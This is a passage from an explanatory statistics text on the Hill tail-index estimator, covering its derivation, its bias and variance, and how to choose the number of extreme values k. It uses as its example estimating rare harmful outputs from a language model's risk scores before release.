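# The Hill estimator and the choice of how many extreme values to use

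## What does the Hill estimator measure?

The Hill estimator is a formula from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations. It uses the largest values in a sample to calculate a single positive number that describes how slowly the probability of even larger values decreases. *A simple general approach to inference about the tail of a distribution* (Hill, 1975) introduced the estimator, and *A Review of More Than One Hundred Pareto-Tail Index Estimators* (Fedotenkov, 2020) calls it the most popular way to estimate this number. Its uses range from insurance losses to city sizes.

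The same need arises when a developer tests a language model before release. Suppose the developer samples 2,000 outputs and gives each one a risk score that is larger for worse outputs, such as a classifier's probability that the output is toxic. Queries can have risk scores too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) score a query by its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. They say typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that at a million queries a day, a failure with probability one in a million occurs about once a day. A test of 2,000 outputs has roughly a 0.2% chance of containing even one such failure.

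So the developer has to extrapolate from the worst scores in the test to worse ones that the test never produced. Most of the sample doesn't help, because scores near the median carry almost no information about the one-in-a-million score. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran a pilot with 2,000 prompts and kept the 100 scores above the 95th percentile. A cut at the 99th percentile would have left 20.

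### Power-law tails

The tail probability at a level x is P(X > x), the chance that the score X of a randomly drawn output exceeds x. The n scores in a sample, sorted from largest to smallest, are the order statistics X(1), X(2), ..., X(n), and the largest of these are called the upper order statistics. With n = 2,000, twenty scores lie above X(21), so the estimated tail probability there is about 1%. The sample has no scores above X(1), so any statement about that region needs an assumption about the shape of the tail.

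The Hill estimator assumes a power law. In the cleanest case, the Pareto distribution, the tail probability is

P(X > x) = (x/σ)^(−α) for x above a minimum value σ.

Doubling x multiplies this probability by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value of x. If α = 1, half of the scores above any level also exceed twice that level; if α = 3, only an eighth do. α is called the tail exponent. The Hill estimator estimates its reciprocal, γ = 1/α, which is called the tail index. A larger γ means a heavier tail.

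Hardly any real data follow a Pareto distribution all the way down, so the theory asks for something weaker, called regular variation:

P(X > x) = x^(−α) · L(x), where L(tx)/L(t) → 1 as t → ∞, for every x > 0.

The factor L is "slowly varying", which means that if its argument is multiplied by a fixed constant, the ratio of the new value of L to the old one approaches 1 as the argument grows. L itself may never settle at a limit. The logarithm is the standard example, with log(2t)/log(t) about 1.10 at t = 1,000 and about 1.03 at t = 10^12. *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) defines a heavy-tailed distribution by this condition.

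It is often easier to start with a probability and find the matching level. The tail quantile function U(t) is the value that a score exceeds with probability 1/t, so one score in a thousand lies above U(1,000). In a sample of n scores, the expected number above U(n) is one, which makes U(n) a rough guide to the size of the maximum. For a Pareto distribution, U(t) = σ·t^γ. Under regular variation, this formula holds up to another slowly varying factor. So when the number of outputs grows tenfold, the typical worst score grows by a factor of about 10^γ, which is 1.8 for γ = 0.25 and 10 for γ = 1.

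Regular variation describes the tail in the limit but does not specify where the power law begins. In *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) illustrate the problem by keeping any distribution's quantiles up to U(t₀) and continuing from there with an exact power law of any exponent. The chance that a sample of n contains a value from the new part is at most n/t₀. With 2,000 scores and t₀ equal to two million, this bound is 0.1%. Two models could have identical score distributions up to that point and tail indices of 0.1 and 2 beyond it, and a test of 2,000 outputs would almost never tell them apart. Estimating γ therefore requires assuming that the tail has already settled into its final shape within the range of the data.

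### Three kinds of tail

A power law is one of the shapes a tail can have. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a shape parameter often written ξ. There are three kinds of tail, depending on whether ξ is positive, zero or negative.

- **Power-law tails** (ξ above zero, and then equal to γ). Wealth is the familiar case. The richest people in a country own many orders of magnitude more than the typical person.
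- **Exponential-type tails** (ξ equal to zero). Human height is close to a normal distribution, which belongs here. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, note that the average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall and that most people's heights fall within 10 inches of that.
- **Bounded tails** (ξ below zero). An exam mark out of 100 spread evenly over its range has such a tail, since it stops dead at the maximum.

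A distribution can be called heavy-tailed without belonging to the first group. Nair and colleagues call a tail heavy if it is heavier than every exponential distribution's. The lognormal distribution (the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is normal) meets that definition, but its tail does not follow a power law and its ξ is zero.

The Hill estimator assumes a power-law tail and cannot show that the tail has some other shape. It averages logarithms of ratios that are all at least 1, so it gives a positive number for any set of unequal positive scores, including exam marks and heights. It does so even for toxicity probabilities, which cannot have a power-law tail on their original scale because they never exceed 1.

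### The formula, worked by hand

Choose a number k, take the k largest scores, and use the next one down, X(k+1), as the threshold. The Hill estimate is

H(k) = (1/k) · Σ log( X(i) / X(k+1) ), summed over i = 1 to k,

with natural logarithms. In words, it is the average distance of the top k scores above the threshold on a logarithmic scale. Hill derived the formula by maximum likelihood, and Vollmer (2003), in *A Survey of Hill's Estimator*, stresses the economy of the approach: the user has to assume a form for the tail only, and can leave the rest of the distribution unspecified.

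Suppose the six largest scores in a test are 40, 22, 15, 11, 9 and 8, on a scale with no upper limit. With k = 5, the threshold is 8.

| Rank i | Score X(i) | Ratio to the threshold | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5.000 | 1.609 |
| 2 | 22 | 2.750 | 1.012 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.875 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.375 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.125 | 0.118 |

The logs add up to 3.686. Dividing by 5 gives H(5) ≈ 0.74, and the reciprocal gives a tail exponent of about 1.36. According to this fit, each doubling of the level multiplies the tail probability by 2^(−1.36), or about 0.39. Two of the five scores above 8 also exceed 16, which roughly agrees with the fit, though five points are weak evidence.

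The top score supplies 44% of the total. If it had been 80 instead of 40, H(5) would have been 0.88 and the exponent 1.14. The logarithm reduces the effect of this change, so H(5) would have risen by only 19%, compared with 41% for the plain average of the five scores. But with so few observations, one output can still change the estimate noticeably.

Some papers use a slightly different formula. Gösgens and colleagues divide by X(k), the smallest of the top k scores, so the last term is always log 1 = 0. For the same six scores, with k = 6, their version divides the same total of 3.686 by six to give 0.61, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.63. The choice of divisor changes the result by about 1% at k = 100, but it matters more with a handful of scores, so it is worth checking which version the software computes.

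Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves H(k) unchanged, because the constant c cancels from each ratio c·X(i)/(c·X(k+1)). If the scores above become 400, 220, 150, 110 and 90 with a threshold of 80, the first ratio is still 400/80 = 5, and the other ratios are also unchanged. Gösgens and colleagues explain that most estimators in practical use have this property because otherwise the estimated tail would depend on whether an insurer records losses in dollars or in millions of dollars. Similarly, risk scores give the same H(k) on a scale from 0 to 1 as on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a constant to every score does change H(k), because an added constant does not cancel from the ratios.

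### What γ implies for averages

The tail index also determines which moments are finite. The moment of order p is the mean of X^p, so the first moment is the ordinary mean, and the variance requires the second. For a positive variable, the moment of order p equals the integral of p·x^(p−1)·P(X > x) over all positive x. When the tail follows a power law, the integrand behaves like x^(p−1−α) times the slowly varying factor for large x. The moment is therefore finite if p is below α = 1/γ and infinite if p is above it. If p equals α, the result depends on the slowly varying factor.

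A γ above 1/2 therefore means infinite variance, and a γ above 1 means that even the mean is infinite. The value 0.74 from the worked example implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. Any actual data set has a finite sample variance, but when the distribution's variance is infinite, the sample variance never settles and keeps jumping upwards as new extreme values arrive. Fedotenkov recalls that the usual law of large numbers requires a finite mean, and that a common version of the central limit theorem requires a finite moment of order higher than two. An average risk score with a textbook error bar can therefore be badly misleading when γ is large. A score with a ceiling doesn't have these problems, because all its moments are finite whatever value H(k) takes.

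### The choice of k

The user must choose k, and the estimate depends on that choice. The six scores above give 0.60, 0.68, 0.76, 0.77 and 0.74 as k runs from 1 to 5. Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, explain that a small k gives a high variance because the estimate averages only a few noisy terms, while a large k can introduce bias because it includes scores from a part of the distribution where the power law does not yet hold. Drees and colleagues note that for independent draws H(k) converges to the true γ along any intermediate sequence, meaning that k grows without limit as n grows while k/n shrinks to zero. This condition only restricts how k changes as the sample grows, so for a single sample of 2,000 it rules out neither k = 20 nor k = 200, and the two may imply quite different levels of risk.

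### Two meanings of "tail index"

The literature uses "tail index" for both γ and α. Lederer and colleagues use it for γ, while Vollmer, Fedotenkov, and Gösgens and colleagues use it for α. Fedotenkov calls γ the "extreme value index". Zhou uses "tail index" for the shape parameter ξ, which can be zero or negative. The meaning of k also varies. Vollmer's survey uses k for the sample size and r for the number of top observations.

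Confusing α with γ can reverse a conclusion. A distribution with a tail index of 3 has a finite mean and variance if the index is α, but an infinite mean if it is γ. Gösgens and colleagues caution against overestimating the tail index, meaning α, because too large an α makes catastrophic values look far rarer than they are; the equivalent mistake with γ is to underestimate it. The quickest way to tell which index a paper uses is to check whether a larger value means a heavier tail (γ) or a lighter one (α).

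## Why does averaging log ratios work?

Hill's formula is an ordinary average. It works because taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential distribution with mean γ.

### From a power law to an average

Suppose the tail probability equals C·x^(−α) exactly for every x above a known threshold u, with no assumption about the scores below u. Among the scores above u, the chance that the ratio X/u exceeds some y ≥ 1 is

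P(X > uy) / P(X > u) = y^(−α).

The constant C and the threshold both cancel, so the ratios follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 and has α as its only unknown. Putting y = e^s gives

P( log(X/u) > s ) = e^(−αs) = e^(−s/γ).

This is the exponential distribution with mean γ, and the obvious way to estimate a mean is to take an average.

Maximum likelihood leads to the same answer. Each log ratio s has density (1/γ)·e^(−s/γ), so the log-likelihood of k independent log ratios with average H is

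ℓ(γ) = −k·( log γ + H/γ ).

Its derivative is k(H − γ)/γ², which is positive when γ is below H and negative when γ is above it, so the function peaks at γ = H. The data enter the function only through H, which is why Haeusler and Segers (2007), in *Assessing confidence intervals for the tail index by Edgeworth expansions*, call H a sufficient statistic. As long as the power law is exact, anyone who knows k and H learns nothing more about γ from the individual ratios.

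The likelihood can be very flat near its peak. For the five log ratios of the worked example, with H = 0.74, the likelihood at γ = 1 is still 81% of its maximum, and at γ = 0.5 it is 65%. Five log ratios therefore hardly distinguish a distribution with an infinite mean (γ = 1) from one with a finite mean (γ = 0.5).

In practice u is unknown, so the formula uses X(k+1) instead. Hill justified this by conditioning on X(k+1). Given its value, the k scores above it behave, apart from their order, like k independent draws from the part of the distribution above that value. If X(k+1) lies in the power-law region, the argument still holds with X(k+1) in place of u. Vollmer, who follows the original paper step by step, shows that Hill first solved the problem for the smallest observations and then got the result for the upper tail by replacing each observation with its reciprocal.

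The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* give another derivation, which starts from the limiting joint distribution of the k largest values as the sample size grows. Maximising the likelihood from this distribution gives the variant of the formula that divides by X(k).

### The gaps between the top scores

The sorted scores depend on each other, which makes their average hard to study directly. In 1953, Alfréd Rényi published a representation that avoids this difficulty by using the gaps between neighbouring scores.

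Averaging log ratios relies on two facts about exponential variables. The smallest of m independent exponential variables, each with mean γ, is exponential with mean γ/m. The exponential distribution is also memoryless, which means that if a variable exceeds some level, the excess has the original distribution.

Now start at log X(k+1) and move upwards. There are k log scores above this point, so the distance to the nearest is exponential with mean γ/k. From there k − 1 log scores remain, and the next gap has mean γ/(k − 1). The last gap, between X(2) and X(1), has mean γ. All the gaps are independent. Multiplying each one by the number of scores above it puts them on the same scale, so the scaled spacings

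i·log( X(i) / X(i+1) ), for i = 1 to k,

are independent exponentials with mean γ.

The average of the first k scaled spacings, i × log(X(i)/X(i+1)), is exactly H(k). The log gap between X(i) and X(i+1) occurs i times in Hill's sum because it is part of the distance from the threshold to each of the top i scores. For the six scores 40, 22, 15, 11, 9 and 8, the scaled spacings are about 0.60, 0.77, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.59.

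| i | log( X(i)/X(i+1) ) | Scaled spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.310 | 0.930 |
| 4 | 0.201 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.589 |

The spacings add up to 3.686, as the log ratios did, so H(5) is again 0.74. H(k) is a running mean of the spacings, and moving from k to k + 1 adds one new spacing and keeps the old ones.

An average is the right summary because the scaled spacings are exponential. Kevei and Viharos (2024), in *Generalized Rényi statistics*, work out what would happen with other distributions. If the scaled spacings were uniform between 0 and 2γ, the maximum-likelihood estimate of γ would be half the largest scaled spacing instead of the average.

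### The exact distribution for Pareto data

Dividing the scaled spacings by γ gives standard exponentials, and the sum of k of those has a gamma distribution with shape k. So for Pareto data

kH(k)/γ follows a Gamma distribution with shape k and scale 1.

Jordanova and Stehlík (2015) state this as an exact result for finite samples in *Flexible Extreme Value Inference and Hill Plots*. This gamma distribution has mean k and variance k, so H(k) is unbiased, with mean γ and standard error γ/√k.

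The relative error is 1/√k, which is 20% for k = 25, 10% for k = 100 and 5% for k = 400. It does not depend on the sample size n. The top 25 scores from a million outputs give the same precision as the top 25 from 2,000, although their threshold lies much further into the tail, where a power law is more plausible.

Errors much larger than the standard error become rare quickly. The chance that H comes out below half of γ is about 11% for k = 5 and about 0.1% for k = 25. Gösgens and colleagues show that this kind of decay does not require exact Pareto data. For every regularly varying tail, the logarithm of the chance that H falls below (1 − θ)γ is approximately −k·f(θ) for large k, where f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ).

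The exponent comes out less well. Because 1/x is a convex function, the average of 1/H is larger than 1 divided by the average of H, and the gamma distribution gives the exact amount:

mean of 1/H = α·k/(k − 1).

1/H overestimates α on average, by 4% for k = 25 and by 25% for k = 5. Multiplying by (k − 1)/k removes this bias, which lowers the estimated exponent in the worked example from 1.36 to 1.09. Vollmer also derives the variance of 1/H, which is α²k²/((k − 1)²(k − 2)). For k = 25, the standard error is about 22% of α, so the 4% bias is small by comparison.

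### When the power law is only approximate

Real scores satisfy regular variation at best. To see what happens then, write each score as X = U(Y), where U is the tail quantile function and P(Y > y) = 1/y. Under regular variation U(t) = t^γ·ℓ(t), with ℓ slowly varying, and the Hill estimate splits into two parts:

H(k) = γ·G + R.

G is the average of k standard exponentials, as before. R is the average of log( ℓ(Y(i)) / ℓ(Y(k+1)) ) over the top k scores, and is the entire contribution of the slowly varying factor ℓ.

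Both k and n/k grow along an intermediate sequence. As k grows, G approaches 1 by the law of large numbers. The threshold rises with n/k, because Y(k+1) is close to n/k, and ℓ changes so little between a high threshold and the top scores that R approaches zero. H(k) therefore converges to γ, a property called consistency.

Mason (1982), in *Laws of Large Numbers for Sums of Extreme Values*, proved this and its converse. If H(k) converges in probability to a finite positive constant for every intermediate sequence, then the distribution must have a regularly varying tail, so a weaker assumption would not be enough. A developer can't use the converse to test for such a tail, though, because it concerns all intermediate sequences as n goes to infinity, and the developer has only one sample.

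Consistency also doesn't guarantee a rate of convergence. *Semiparametric lower bounds for tail-index estimation* (Beirlant, Bouquiaux and Werker, 2006) shows that no estimator is uniformly consistent over the whole class of regularly varying tails. Any estimator will converge more slowly than a proposed rate, however slow, for some distributions in the class. A guaranteed rate requires an extra assumption about ℓ.

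### Why a limit law needs a further condition

A standard error is only useful if the estimate scatters around the right value. Subtracting γ and multiplying by √k gives

√k·(H(k) − γ) = γ·√k·(G − 1) + √k·R.

By the central limit theorem, the first term approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance γ². The second term is the product of √k, which goes to infinity, and R, which goes to zero. Regular variation does not determine how fast R shrinks, so the product may go to zero, approach a nonzero constant or grow without limit.

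Csörgő and Mason proved in 1985 that, for a large subclass of regularly varying tails, H(k) is still asymptotically normal when centred at the true mean log ratio above the level U(n/k) instead of at γ. This mean equals γ when the power law is exact; otherwise it changes with n and k and only approaches γ. But Vollmer reports that Csörgő and Viharos constructed a regularly varying distribution for which H(k), with k = n^(2/3), has no proper limit distribution under any centring and scaling. In *Asymptotic normality of least-squares estimators of tail indices*, Csörgő and Viharos show that each of three least-squares estimators can be centred so that it is asymptotically normal over the whole class of regularly varying tails.

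The usual remedy is the second-order condition, which specifies how fast the tail approaches a power law. It requires a function A(t), shrinking to zero at rate t^ρ, such that for every x > 0

( U(tx)/U(t) − x^γ ) / A(t) → x^γ·(x^ρ − 1)/ρ as t → ∞,

with log x replacing the last fraction when ρ = 0. If k is an intermediate sequence and √k·A(n/k) approaches a finite number λ, then

√k·(H(k) − γ) → Normal( λ/(1 − ρ), γ² ).

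When λ is zero, the limit is centred on γ, and the standard error γ/√k from the Pareto case applies. When λ is not zero, a bias of the same order as the standard error remains.

Hall proved the first result of this type in 1982, for tails of the form C·x^(−α) times a correction that approaches 1 at the rate x^(−β). Haeusler and Teugels's *On asymptotic normality of Hill's estimator for the exponent of regular variation* (1985) gives a general condition for determining the admissible k, but applying it requires some knowledge of the tail. De Haan and Resnick showed in 1998 that normality around a moving centre holds under relatively weak assumptions, but that centring at γ itself requires something like the second-order condition.

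These conditions restrict k much more for some ℓ than for others. For Hall's tails with β = α, k must grow more slowly than n^(2/3). If the tail instead contains a power of log x as a factor, k must grow more slowly than (log n)². Going from 2,000 outputs to two million multiplies n^(2/3) by 100 but (log n)² by only about 3.6, so the extra data would allow little extra precision in the logarithmic case.

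Kevei and Viharos object that the second-order condition is a strict assumption that nobody can verify in practice. The objection is fair, because A(t) describes small departures from a power law where the sample has few points. The condition is better read as a requirement for the textbook standard error to be right.

### Could another estimator do better?

For exact Pareto data, each log ratio carries Fisher information 1/γ² about γ. The Cramér–Rao inequality therefore implies that no unbiased estimator based on k of them can have a variance below γ²/k, and H has that variance.

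Beirlant and colleagues extend the result beyond the Pareto distribution. They take a regularly varying distribution and shift its tail index γ by a small multiple of 1/√k above a high level, leaving the rest unchanged. A shift of this size is just hard enough to detect that it limits the precision of any estimator. Their bound applies to regular estimators, meaning those whose error has the same limiting distribution with or without the shift. If such an estimator converges at the rate 1/√k, its limiting error is a normal variable with variance γ² plus independent noise. Under the second-order condition, the Hill estimator attains the minimal variance γ², though it may still be biased.

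Two other results also favour Hill, by different standards. Marohn, in *Local Asymptotic Normality in Extreme Value Index Estimation*, finds it asymptotically minimax in local extreme value models, meaning its worst-case risk is the lowest possible in the limit. Gösgens and colleagues consider the chance of overestimating α, which is the dangerous error. They multiply 1/H by 1 − θ and prove that no scale-invariant estimator using the same top k scores can make this chance fall faster without being more biased.

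The Hill estimator assumes a heavy tail. A user who does not want to assume this can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses and estimate its shape ξ, but this estimate is less precise when the true tail is a power law. Its variance is then about (1 + γ)²/k, according to *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*. With γ = 0.5 and k = 25, its standard error is 0.30, compared with 0.10 for Hill.

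All of these comparisons hold k fixed or consider only variance. An estimator with less bias can use a larger k and may be more accurate overall, so an "efficient" estimator in this sense is not necessarily the most accurate for a given sample. Haeusler and Segers note that the literature is full of alternatives, each better than its competitors in at least some situations, according to its inventors.

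### Reading the theorems with k = 25

The conditions on an intermediate sequence describe how k changes as n grows, so they do not restrict the choice of k in a single sample. For example, using 25 scores out of 2,000 is consistent with both k ≈ n^0.42, which satisfies the conditions, and k = n/80, which does not.

Treating the average of the log ratios as normally distributed causes little error when k = 25. Haeusler and Segers calculate corrections to the normal approximation, and the leading one is at most 0.133/√k, which is under 3 percentage points for this k. The error arises mainly because the exact distribution, a gamma distribution, is lopsided. A normal distribution puts 2.5% of its probability more than 1.96 standard errors below the mean and 2.5% equally far above it, whereas the gamma distribution for k = 25 puts about 1.3% below and 3.5% above. Using the gamma distribution directly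 avoids this error.

With 25 scores out of 2,000, n/k is 80. Whether that is large enough for R to be negligible depends on a slowly varying factor that the developer doesn't know. A larger k reduces the noise in G but doesn't make R smaller.

A limit that holds k at 25 while only n grows suits this reader better. Jordanova and Stehlík show that kH/γ then approaches the same gamma distribution under regular variation alone, with no second-order condition. Because √k is now fixed, R only has to go to zero, at any rate. *Fixed-k Asymptotic Inference About Tail Properties* (2017) uses this idea to construct confidence intervals for high quantiles and for averages of the values beyond them. These intervals require extreme value theory to hold only for the k largest observations, and in small-sample simulations they covered the true values about as often as intended.

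If k is fixed, sampling more outputs does not make the estimate more precise. With k = 25, the relative standard error stays at 20%. To halve it while keeping the cut at the top 1.25%, the developer needs 100 scores above the threshold, which requires 8,000 outputs.

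## Why does the estimate change as more observations are used?

For exact Pareto data, increasing k only reduces noise, because every scaled spacing has the same mean γ. Most other heavy tails approach a power law gradually. Each lower threshold then adds a spacing whose mean is a little further from γ, so H(k) drifts. The second-order condition lets us calculate the size of this drift.

### How a tail departs from a power law

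Under an exact power law, log U(tx) − log U(t) equals γ·log x for every t and x. The second-order condition describes the discrepancy that remains when this is true only in the limit. In the logarithmic form that Drees and colleagues use, it requires

( log U(tx) − log U(t) − γ·log x ) / A(t) → (x^ρ − 1)/ρ as t → ∞, for every x > 0.

This is equivalent to the earlier version, which used the ratio U(tx)/U(t), because log(1 + ε) is close to ε when ε is small.

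Here t sets the starting level, and x sets how much further out to go. With t = 100 and x = 10, the numerator compares the one-in-a-hundred score with the one-in-a-thousand score. Under a pure power law, the log distance between them would be γ·log x. A(t) gives the size of the discrepancy at level t, and its sign shows whether the real distance is longer or shorter. ρ controls how fast the discrepancy disappears. When t grows tenfold, A(t) shrinks by a factor of about 10 if ρ = −1, but only about 1.8 if ρ = −1/4.

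The right-hand side describes how the discrepancy grows with x. For ρ = −1 it is 1 − 1/x, which levels off at 1, and for ρ = 0 it becomes log x, which grows without bound. The limit must have this form because moving from t to txy must produce the same discrepancy in one step as in two. The second step starts at tx, where A is about x^ρ·A(t), so the limit h satisfies h(xy) = h(x) + x^ρ·h(y). Apart from pathological functions, the only solutions are multiples of (x^ρ − 1)/ρ.

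### From the condition to the bias

As before, write each score as U(Y) with P(Y > y) = 1/y. The threshold is close to U(t) with t = n/k, and the k values of Y above t behave like t·Z, where P(Z > z) = 1/z for z ≥ 1. Each log ratio in Hill's sum is then approximately

log U(tZ) − log U(t) ≈ γ·log Z + A(t)·(Z^ρ − 1)/ρ.

Since log Z is a standard exponential variable, the first term has mean γ. The density of Z is 1/z², so the mean of Z^ρ is the integral of z^(ρ−2) from 1 to infinity, which is 1/(1 − ρ). Subtracting 1 and dividing by ρ gives 1/(1 − ρ) again. Therefore

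mean of H(k) ≈ γ + A(n/k)/(1 − ρ).

*The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) derives the same constant and bounds the error of the approximation. Given the threshold, the distribution of √k·(H(k) − γ) differs from a normal distribution with this shifted mean by a term of order 1/√k, plus a term that is small compared with √k·A(n/k).

The factor 1/(1 − ρ) comes from averaging the scaled spacings. The i-th spacing has a mean of about γ + A(n/i), so the spacings next to the maximum are nearly unbiased and those next to the threshold are the most biased. Each increase in k adds a spacing that is more biased than all the earlier ones. The average bias is half of A(n/k) when ρ = −1 and 80% of it when ρ = −1/4.

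The bias can be positive or negative. For many textbook distributions A is positive, and the Hill estimator makes the tail look too heavy. Kevei and Viharos simulate a case with the opposite sign, a slightly perturbed Pareto distribution with U(t) = √t·(1 + 1/(2t)), for which γ = 0.5 and A(t) is about −1/(2t). With k near n, the average estimate falls to about 0.31, and they conclude from samples of 5,000 that the estimator works only for small k. A negative bias is more dangerous for risk scores because it makes the tail look too light.

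### The Hall–Welsh class

Numbers for the bias require a formula for A. Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026), in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators*, work with the Hall–Welsh class, in which

U(t) = C·t^γ·( 1 + (γβ/ρ)·t^ρ + smaller terms ), with C > 0, β ≠ 0 and ρ < 0.

Taking logarithms and subtracting γ·log x leaves γβ·t^ρ·(x^ρ − 1)/ρ, so A(t) = γβ·t^ρ. The constant β scales the departure relative to γ.

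The constants ρ and β can be calculated directly for some distributions, such as the Fréchet, where P(X > x) = 1 − exp(−x^(−1/γ)). Solving for the quantile gives U(t) = (−log(1 − 1/t))^(−γ), and expanding the logarithm turns this into t^γ·(1 − γ/(2t) + ...). Matching terms gives ρ = −1 and β = 1/2.

The values in the table come from Drees and colleagues and from *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* (Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant, 2019). The Burr distribution has the tail (1 + x^(−ρ/γ))^(1/ρ), so γ can be any positive number and ρ any negative number.

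| Distribution | γ | ρ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | any positive value | −1 | 1/2 |
| Burr | any positive value | any negative value | 1 |
| Generalized Pareto, positive shape | the shape | −γ | 1 |
| Student t, ν degrees of freedom | 1/ν | −2/ν | depends on ν |
| Log-gamma | any positive value | 0 | outside the class |
| Exact Pareto | any positive value | none | no departure |

The exact Pareto distribution has no ρ because the numerator in the condition is zero.

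In the generalized Pareto and Student t families, a lighter tail has a ρ closer to zero, so moderately heavy tails converge most slowly. A Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has γ = 0.1 and ρ = −0.2. When Bladt and colleagues drew 1,000 absolute values from it, the Hill estimate had a large bias for almost every number of extreme values used, and only the most extreme quantiles resembled a power law.

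### The best k

Adding the variance to the squared bias gives the asymptotic mean squared error,

γ²/k + A(n/k)²/(1 − ρ)².

In the Hall–Welsh class this equals γ² times

1/k + β²·(k/n)^(−2ρ)/(1 − ρ)².

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

1/k² = (−2ρ)·β²·k^(−2ρ−1)·n^(2ρ)/(1 − ρ)²,

and solving for k gives

best k = ( (1 − ρ)²·n^(−2ρ) / (−2ρ·β²) )^(1/(1 − 2ρ)).

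The tail index γ cancels out of this formula, so the best k depends only on n, ρ and β. In *Several new tail index estimators*, Paulauskas and Vaičiulis (2015) use the formula with estimates of ρ and β.

Multiplying the derivative equation by k shows that, at the best k, the variance is −2ρ times the squared bias. So

squared bias / variance = 1/(−2ρ).

Danielsson and de Vries (1997), in *Beyond the Sample*, obtain the same ratio by optimising the threshold instead of k. Bias and variance contribute equally to the error when ρ = −1/2. When ρ is closer to zero, bias contributes more, so a standard error, which measures only variance, leaves out most of the error even at the optimal k.

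### Three tails and 2,000 scores

For Fréchet data with n = 2,000, the formula gives k = (4 × 2,000² / 0.5)^(1/3), or about 317. At that k, the bias is about 4% of γ and the standard error about 6%.

Simulations by Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the formula is accurate here. They drew 2,500 Fréchet samples with γ = 0.5 at each of several sample sizes and found the k with the smallest error. The Hill estimates at that k averaged 0.525 for n = 1,000 and 0.519 for n = 2,500, close to the formula's predictions of 0.525 and 0.518.

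The estimator is much less accurate for a Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4. The best k is (1.5625 × √2,000 / 0.5)^(2/3), or about 27. At that k, the bias is about 27% and the standard error about 19%. The next table adds a generalized Pareto distribution with γ = 1/2, which lies between the two. All errors are percentages of γ, and the total error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Distribution | ρ | Best k | Bias | Standard error | Total error | Data needed to halve the total error |
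|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | −1 | 317 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 8 times as much |
| Generalized Pareto, γ = 1/2 | −1/2 | 67 | 12% | 12% | 17% | 16 times as much |
| Burr | −1/4 | 27 | 27% | 19% | 33% | 64 times as much |

For a slowly converging tail, the optimum can be to use only a few dozen extreme observations, and the estimate is still poor. A developer with 2,000 scores from the Burr distribution would need 128,000 scores to reduce the total error to about 17%.

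Even the 27% is optimistic. For a Burr distribution, the mean log ratio above U(t) has an exact expansion,

γ·( 1 + t^ρ/(1 − ρ) + t^(2ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) + t^(3ρ)/(1 − 3ρ) + ... ),

and the bias formula keeps only the first correction. With t = 2,000/27 and ρ = −1/4, t^ρ is 0.34, so the later terms matter, and the full series gives a bias of about 38%. For the Fréchet example the neglected terms add less than half a percentage point.

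The Burr example isn't exotic either. If γ = 1/4, its tail is (1 + x)^(−4), which is a generalized Pareto distribution.

Choosing k too large does more damage than choosing it too small. With k = 27 on the Fréchet data, the estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 19%, but the bias nearly vanishes. With k = 317 on the Burr data, the average estimate is about 2.1 times the true γ, yet the textbook standard error is only 6% of the estimate, which makes the result look precise despite the bias.

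### Why ρ = 0 is the hardest case

When ρ is close to zero, reducing k increases the variance but hardly reduces the bias. At the best k, the total error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(ρ/(1 − 2ρ)), where n is the sample size. This is n^(−1/3) for ρ = −1 and n^(−1/6) for ρ = −1/4, and the exponent approaches zero as ρ does. At ρ = 0, the formula for the best k fails because it divides by zero.

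No estimator can guarantee a faster rate than this over the whole class of tails whose departure from a power law shrinks at least as fast as t^ρ. According to *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient* (2013), Hall proved in 1982 that the Hill estimator reaches this rate with a suitable k, and Hall and Welsh proved a matching lower bound in 1984. Methods that subtract the estimated bias can do better only by assuming more about the tail.

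The log-gamma distribution, in which log X has a gamma distribution, is the usual example with ρ = 0. Bladt and colleagues use one with γ = 1 and a gamma shape of 3/2. The mean log ratio above a threshold can be calculated exactly for this distribution, and it gives the following biases:

| Share of the sample above the threshold | Bias of the Hill estimator |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% |
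| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

For a log-gamma tail, going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of observations removes only about a quarter of the bias, compared with about 90% for a Fréchet tail. In a sample of 2,000, it also reduces k from 20 to 2. In a simulation by Bladt and colleagues with 1,000 observations, the log-gamma estimates looked stable up to k of about 500 despite their large bias, so stability alone is weak evidence that the observations used follow a power law.

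Much of the theory on choosing the best k leaves this case out. Paulauskas and Vaičiulis assume that ρ is below zero. Danielsson and de Vries note that there are only two non-trivial kinds of second-order expansion, one with a power of x and one with a logarithm. They develop their method only for the power, because the logarithmic correction decays too slowly for the same method to work.

### Why the condition cannot be verified

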